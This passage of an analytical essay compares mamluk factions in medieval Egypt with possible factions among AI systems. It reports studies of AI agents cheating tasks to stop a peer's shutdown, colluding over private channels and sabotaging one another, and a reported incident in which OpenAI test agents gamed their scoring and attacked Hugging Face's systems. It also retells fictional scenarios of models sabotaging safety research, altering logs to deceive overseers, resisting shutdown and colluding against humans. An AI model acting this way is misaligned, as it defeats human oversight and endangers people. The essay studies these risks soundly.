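| Shuffled names, scored by name | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled names, scored by true family | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

Groups divided along whatever names they saw, even when the names were false or the researchers had replaced the family names with colours. Without names, agents from different families mixed freely. The divisions also hurt performance, as groups with names succeeded in 81% of the strictly cooperative games, compared with 96% for groups without names.

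The agents coordinated by label in games where they had little else to go on. An agent that must vote to remove somebody, and has no reason to choose one peer over another, may use the label for lack of anything else. The removal game, which forces this choice every round, produced the sharper divisions. In a further version, the group had to answer difficult science questions, so the agents had a better guide than the label. They still clustered by label, though less sharply than in the removal game, and answered correctly less often than groups without labels. The researchers tested only fairly small open-weight models, so it isn't clear that the strongest models would behave the same way.

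### Do models favour AI over humans?

Models favour AI-written text when they judge writing. In the 2025 version of Laurito and colleagues' experiment, every model chose AI-written product descriptions more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. Models chose GPT-4's descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

AI writing might be better, and for scientific papers this is quite possible. In the 2024 version, a small sample of human research assistants, who could also answer that they had no preference, chose GPT-4's summaries of papers 60% of the time but its product descriptions only 28% of the time. Laurito and colleagues therefore regard the product results as evidence of discrimination and the results for papers as inconclusive. The models weren't told who had written the texts, so they were probably responding to style,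 and a person who used AI to write a description would benefit just as much as an AI system would.

Results are less consistent when sources are explicitly labelled as AI or human. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested followed mistaken AI assistants more often than mistaken humans, but they did not discount human opinions as they did those of a rival colour group. The researchers suggest that training may have taught models to defer to people. Cassel and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Xie and colleagues in which most models playing a trust game sent less money to AI partners than to human ones, so a model can prefer AI-written prose and still trust people more with money.

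### Do models protect other AI systems?

Potter and colleagues (2026) found that AI models sometimes cheated on a task to prevent the shutdown of another AI agent when doing the task properly would have led to it. They call this behaviour peer-preservation. The models cheated more when the records showed that the two had worked well together. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication posted on the forum LessWrong, found the same tendency in five models, although its rates sometimes differed a good deal from the original ones.

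The replication also replaced the threatened agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. The models protected the human about as much as the AI agent. That counts against a special loyalty to AI and suggests a general reluctance to harm a colleague, even when instructed to report honestly. The replication didn't vary who had developed the threatened agent, so it can't show whether models are more protective of agents from their own developer.

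Cassel and colleagues provide some evidence on that point from a situation in which a researcher asks a model to design experiments that might be unpleasant for the AI system under study, such as setting it impossible tasks. The designing model could add protections without being asked. In the impossible-task experiments, Claude gave the subject a way to leave 29% of the time, GPT 18% and Gemini 2%. Claude favoured its own family in this situation too, so the other system's family name does affect how much protection Claude gives it, at least when designing experiments.

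Claude also expressed more concern for larger models. Across 66 open-weight models, the ranking by parameter count closely matched the ranking by concern (a correlation of 0.86). When asked to deceive a very small model, Claude reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue." An agent that favoured systems of its own origin would have little reason to rank other systems by size. The pattern fits better with the idea that larger systems are more likely to have experiences worth caring about.

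The models mostly protected other systems openly, and Cassel and colleagues saw none covertly sabotage the research it was helping with. They cite a different study in which Gemini 3.1 Pro did so, after the researchers had written the start of its reasoning to include concerns about the welfare of AI systems. A model can protect another without forming an alliance with it, and Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has yet established a link in current models between concern for other systems and collusion with them.

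### The Hugging Face attack

The largest known case of joint action by AI agents involved a single developer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate isolated environments communicated on an unauthorised message board. They first worked out how to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the result. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

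The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of METR's report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. Some readers objected to OpenAI's restrictions on the investigators' access, so the account of the agents' motives may be incomplete.

METR, quoted by Cassel and colleagues, found that agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some risked their own scores to test techniques for the rest. Soffer and colleagues note that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective". Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents may have thought of the whole group as a larger self, in which case helping one another would not have been altruism. Other commentators think the agents learned to cooperate when OpenAI trained them in groups.

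All the agents came from OpenAI, so the attack can't show whether they would have excluded or opposed agents from another company. They also had the same kind of task and the same message board, either of which might have brought agents of mixed origin together too. About 500 agents on the board did not join the attack, despite their common origin. A comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong quotes one that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out.

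Anthropic's research on groups of Claude agents, which Cassel and colleagues also cite, found both cooperation and conflict within one model family. The agents colluded "almost immediately" when they had a private channel, and sabotaged one another when the researchers gave them conflicting objectives.

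## Would architecture or training origin divide AI systems as ethnic origin divided the mamluks?

Mamluks from the same birthplace often had different masters, so historians can sometimes tell whether a man sided with his countrymen or with his master's household. The same comparison isn't possible for most AI systems, because one company both builds the base model and does the later training. If every Claude model took one side in a dispute and every GPT model took the other, the split would resemble Circassians against Turks and one household against another equally well.

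The Arabic distinction between the *ustadh*, who freed a mamluk, and the *makhdum*, whom the mamluk served afterwards, helps a little. A developer resembles the ustadh, and an operator, the business or agency that runs agents for its own purposes, resembles the makhdum. Operators often run models from several developers, so most ties between systems of different origin come through them. The other exception is a company that further trains someone else's open-weight model. The base model and the later training then come from different companies, much as the slave trade separated a mamluk's birthplace from his household.

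*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a Substack essay, also compares mamluks with AI. It calls their purchase and training "a masterpiece of alignment engineering", because the caliphs of Baghdad wanted soldiers more pliable than their tribal allies. The comparison is about how owners secure obedience and doesn't address whether the soldiers would divide among themselves, or along what lines.

Architecture has no clear mamluk counterpart. Physique is perhaps the nearest, but everyone could see a man's height, and an agent normally can't see how another agent's network is built. AI 2027, a fictional forecast of a race between an American AI company and a Chinese one, treats architecture as a poor guide to loyalty. In one of its two endings, the models Safer-1 and Safer-2 have similar architectures, but Safer-1 has goals its developers did not intend, while Safer-2 has the intended goals because its developers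 trained it differently. In the other ending, the model Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, with a very different architecture, and the two collude because Agent-4 built Agent-5 to serve it. These are guesses about systems nobody has made, so they show only that informed forecasters find such cases plausible.

### The conditions that gave origin its weight

Origin mattered in Egyptian politics because several things were true at once. Shared masters worked in the opposite direction and reduced its weight.

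| Condition | In Egypt | For AI systems now |
|---|---|---|
| A marker others can read | Names, looks, speech | Only where operators show model names |
| Unequal treatment | Turks and Mongols married into the royal family | Common, and by model |
| Separate supply | The steppe and the Caucasus | Partly |
| A patron who rewards origin | Hajji, and probably Barquq | Mainly companies using their own models |
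| A prize one group can seize | The throne and its revenues | Hardly any |
| Ties that cut across origin | Shared masters | Shared operators and tasks |

An AI agent's origin is usually visible because an operator has put the model's name where other agents can read it. In experiments, agents clustered by these names, even when the names were false, and mixed freely without them. An operator can therefore remove the marker by deleting a line of text. Future markers may be harder to remove. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, an early 2026 scenario whose author worked with the AI Futures Project, describes researchers learning to recognise a model by a "fingerprint" that it can't easily disguise, and inspectors searching other countries' servers for it. The author regards this as highly uncertain.

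Unequal treatment follows model lines more closely than it followed ethnic lines in Cairo, because a developer that retires or restricts a model does so for every copy. In the same scenario, the US government shuts down Agent-4, made by the company OpenBrain, but lets a rival company keep running its own model, Elara-3. An agent that starts each job with no record of earlier ones has nothing to resent, so grievances may not accumulate as they did among the mamluks. But Agent-4 doesn't need a grievance to act. It plans to escape because it expects a shutdown to stop it from achieving its goals.

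AI systems have less separate origins than the mamluks did, because their developers' training data overlap, and theft could mix those origins further. In the scenario AI 2027, the Chinese company DeepCent steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 and trains the model further, so related models work for both sides.

Patrons have far more control over the origin of their AI systems than any sultan had over the origin of his mamluks. Barquq could buy only the boys whom dealers brought, and changing the army took years. An operator can replace every agent with a different model in an afternoon. Companies have commercial reasons to prefer their own models, and governments may add political ones. In the 2026 scenario, Washington sets aside 15% of the country's AI computing power for countries that accept inspections meant to show they aren't running Agent-4, and it threatens countries that do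 run it with trade restrictions. The blocs that form are made up of countries. It seems to me that if AI systems end up divided by origin in the near future, it will most likely be because people sorted them this way.

Of the conditions that divided the mamluks, today's AI systems most clearly lack a prize to fight over. Mamluk factions fought over the throne because its holder handed out estates and could buy more mamluks. The AI equivalent would be control of computing power and of how the next models are trained. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 seeks that control when it designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. As long as people decide what to train and which agents to run, agents that share a base model gain little by uniting against the rest.

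Egypt met all these conditions to some degree before 1382, yet origin seldom decided who fought beside whom. Fewer of these conditions hold for AI systems, which is a reason to expect weak divisions by origin among them. However, Egyptian households separated men of the same origin, while an AI system's base model and later training usually come from the same developer and so reinforce the same grouping.

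### A thousand agents

An invented example shows what evidence could distinguish the possible faction lines. Of 1,000 agents, 600 use base model A and 400 use base model B. Two operators each run 300 A agents and 200 B agents. Of the 499,500 possible pairs of agents, about 52% share a base model, 50% share an operator and 26% share both.

Suppose a dispute divides the agents into two sides. The table shows what to expect if agents side with those that share their base model, their operator, or a goal that is spread evenly across both models and both operators.

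| The pair shares | Share of pairs | Base model decides | Operator decides | An unrelated goal decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and operator | 26% | Same side | Same side | Same side about half the time |
| Base model only | 26% | Same side | Opposite sides | Same side about half the time |
| Operator only | 24% | Opposite sides | Same side | Same side about half the time |
| Neither | 24% | Opposite sides | Opposite sides | Same side about half the time |

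Splitting the 1,000 agents by base model would put 600 on one side and 400 on the other, while splitting them by operator would put 500 on each side. If agents trusted only those who shared both their base model and their operator, they would form four groups of 300, 300, 200 and 200. No group would have a majority, so each would need allies, roughly as a mamluk household did in the 1370s. If the agents united against people, all 1,000 would be on the same side.

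Only pairs that share a base model or an operator, but not both, can separate the effects of the two. Suppose that pairs sharing both took the same side 80% of the time, pairs sharing only an operator 70%, pairs sharing only a base model 50%, and pairs sharing neither 40%. A shared operator would then add 30 points and a shared base model 10. Even with half a million pairs, this finding would be less solid than it sounds, because the pairs all come from a single dispute between two operators, and a second dispute might go differently.

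If one operator ran all the A agents and the other ran all the B agents, 52% of the pairs would share both ties and the rest neither, so no one could tell from the sides the agents took which tie had mattered. Companies that run only their own models create this arrangement.

An agent that cared about winning would also have a reason to emphasize or play down its origin depending on the size of its group. A agents would win a contest between base models, while B agents would do better in one between operators, or by bargaining with some of the A agents. Mamluk amirs faced the same choice about origin, which may help explain why Barquq, who had few men of his own in 1380, recruited his defeated rival's Turks.

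### Copies and close relatives

The best argument that AI systems would side with their own kind starts from exact copies. *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs*, a post on the Alignment Forum (AGIs are AI systems with roughly human breadth of ability), starts from the premise that you could predict an identical copy of yourself much better than you could predict a stranger. Exact copies are the extreme case of the disputed reasoning about similar players in the prisoner's dilemma, which would let them cooperate even if they couldn't communicate.

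AI 2027 imagines the copies of Agent-4 as something closer to one organism. Single copies don't mind being shut down, because it happens to them all the time, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence. By contrast, even mamluk "brothers" bought by the same sultan were separate men, each with his own career to lose.

However, AI systems with the same goals can still divide if those goals refer to themselves. Two copies that each want a high score for themselves will compete for the last place on a shared computer. A Redwood Research post raises this possibility and adds that a misaligned AI system may not be sure that other systems share its goals. That uncertainty grows as soon as copies receive different instructions. Even among Claude agents, conflicting objectives led to sabotage.

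The argument is harder to make for relatives that are not exact copies. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI system able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own improved version, for the same familiar reasons that people worry about powerful AI. If he is right, shared descent does not guarantee safety, and a system's closest relative might be its most dangerous rival.

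AI 2027 contains both outcomes. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and is trained much further. Agent-3 then finds evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and people learn of it. To avoid the risk Salib describes, Agent-4 treats its successor's loyalty as a technical problem and puts its research effort into solving it. OpenBrain had tried and failed to do the same with Agent-4. So the argument from copies is strong for identical systems with the same instructions, but weakens quickly as training and instructions diverge. It gives little support to a "GPT party" that includes every model OpenAI has made.

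### Deals between systems of different origin

Other forecasters expect AI systems from rival countries to cooperate against the people who made them. In the race ending of AI 2027, the Chinese model DeepCent-2 and the American model Agent-5 have somewhat different goals. They "aren't trivially allies", but they agree to support each other's interests against people. They later design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which their governments believe will serve both nations but which serves a compromise between the two AI systems.

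The bargain is different in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, where DeepCent-2 is still misaligned but its American counterpart, Safer-4, is not. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Neither side trusts the other, so they again rely on Consensus-1, this time to enforce the deal. Safer-4 gets the larger share because it and its American partners are stronger, not because of its origin.

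*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* explains in more detail why such deals hold. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights because it sees DeepCent's model, Deep-1, as a possible ally. Each would do best by cooperating for as long as that was useful and then betraying the other. At first, neither does so because neither can take power alone. They merge hundreds of thousands of copies of both models into one organisation. A later deal with Elara-3 could break down as soon as one party pulled ahead, so the three design a new system to enforce it. Barquq and Baraka's partnership also depended on mutual need, and it lasted until Barquq could win without Baraka. Mamluk amirs swore oaths, but they had no way to build an enforcer that both sides could trust.

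The scenario is weaker evidence for alliances across origins than it first appears. DeepCent made Deep-1 by further training the stolen Agent-2, which comes from the same OpenBrain line as Agent-4, so the two conspirators share an ancestry. Elara-3, which stays loyal to people, comes from another company. The author explains the alliance by the two models' goals and their weakness against the United States, but an observer who saw only which side each model took could reasonably conclude that they had divided by ancestry.

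The Alignment Forum post argues more generally that AI systems could conspire with one another. One argument, which resembles the argument from copies, is that better reasoners would reason more alike whatever their starting points, so very capable systems could predict one another and conspire without communicating. Another is that they could build a successor whose goals were a weighted mixture of their own. People couldn't join such a deal because they couldn't check the successor's goals.

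The post's preferred version is plainer. Two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a tribe. A member of the tribe offers to help whichever nation promises him protection, but the nations' envoys meet each other far more often than they meet him. One nation uses his offer as a bargaining chip, the other learns of it and makes a better offer, and they end up dividing the land between them. They can do this despite their hatred because they negotiate faster and in more detail with each other than with him.

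That argument is convincing about who gets to negotiate, but less so about whether the negotiators can keep their promises. A footnote concedes that each party might sabotage a joint successor while they were building it. *AI 2027 Response* presses this objection, arguing that a model's values may be inseparable from its whole architecture, and that extracting them might take too long even for a system that knew how. Agent-5 and its Chinese rival might then rather fight than gamble on a successor, or might agree to let chance decide which of them is eliminated. On this view, architecture does matter as an obstacle to a deal, because the less two systems' networks have in common, the harder it may be to combine their goals or to verify that someone has done so.

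AI 2027 answers this partly by making Agent-4 so good at understanding neural networks that it can rewrite much of itself as readable code. Nobody knows whether real systems could do this, but the answer probably matters more to alliances between AI systems than any feeling of kinship does.

### Goals before origin

A LessWrong comment under *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* accepts that AI systems would form coalitions, but expects them to divide by alignment rather than origin. It argues that misaligned systems want power for themselves to pursue more or less random goals, so they are as much at odds with each other as with people. Partly aligned systems would share some concern for humanity and could unite around it without having to negotiate. The misaligned systems might then form a coalition in response. On this view, two models from one company could easily end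 up on opposite sides.

If one developer's training instils concern for people and another's does not, a division by goals would also be a division by developer, as in the Elara-3 scenario. A historian of those events would find it hard to separate the effects of goals and developer, just as it is hard to tell whether Sha'ban's former mamluks fought for Mintash in Cairo in 1389 because of their household or because of their grievance.

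The strength of this reply depends on how consistently developers shape their models. If all of a company's models share goals that no other company's models have, origin will predict sides very well, even if no system cares about it. But existing models from rival companies make strikingly similar errors and decisions, and one company's successive models can differ a good deal. I therefore expect goals and instructions to predict sides better than origin, which would be a rough clue to goals when nothing better is available. I would change my mind if developers began to train models for loyalty to particular people. AI 2027 warns of "secret loyalties", in which a few insiders secretly make AI systems obedient to themselves and have those systems build obedient successors. Such a group of systems would be the closest AI equivalent of a mamluk household, though much more disciplined.

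### Whether a split would help people

Some people hope to keep control of powerful AI systems by playing them off against each other. The mamluk record offers limited support for this. Rival factions sometimes needed the population's help, as Sha'ban did in 1367 and Barquq did at Karak. Outsiders could also mediate, as the shaykhs and judges did between Barquq and Baraka, because they held a religious authority that neither amir could openly defy.

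None of this gave the townspeople a share in government. The factions fought in their streets, and backing the losing side could be dangerous, as the scholars who had sanctioned war on Barquq may have found. The amirs also shared a language, Turkish, that most Egyptians did not speak. This fits the argument that rivals who can talk easily to each other will settle matters without consulting anyone else.

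Egypt is too hopeful a precedent in one respect. Every mamluk faction lived on revenue from land that Egyptians farmed, so none had reason to get rid of them. AI systems that controlled factories and robots might not need people's labour. In the scenario AI 2027, DeepCent-2 regards the Chinese population as a nuisance, and in the race ending people have nothing left to offer by the time Consensus-1 kills them.

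The AI 2027 endings suggest that a split between AI systems helps only people who have at least one trustworthy system on their side. In one, Safer-4 accurately tells the White House about DeepCent-2's secret offer, while the Chinese government hears only the cover story. In the other, both systems are misaligned and fake a rivalry that would look real from outside. Each warns its own government about the other's weapons, and both governments give the systems more control.

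When rival systems inform on each other, their accusations can be hard to verify. In the 2026 scenario, the US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous, but Agent-4 has altered its own logs and draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's, so the scientists can't tell which to believe. Historians face a similar problem with Barquq's informant in June 1380, because an accusation from an enemy of the accused is worth little without evidence that someone else can check.

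Operators can use the differences between models in a more modest way that requires no hostility, by having one developer's model check another's work. Errors that the models share limit the benefit. Operators can also remove the models' names first so that no model judges its own family more leniently.
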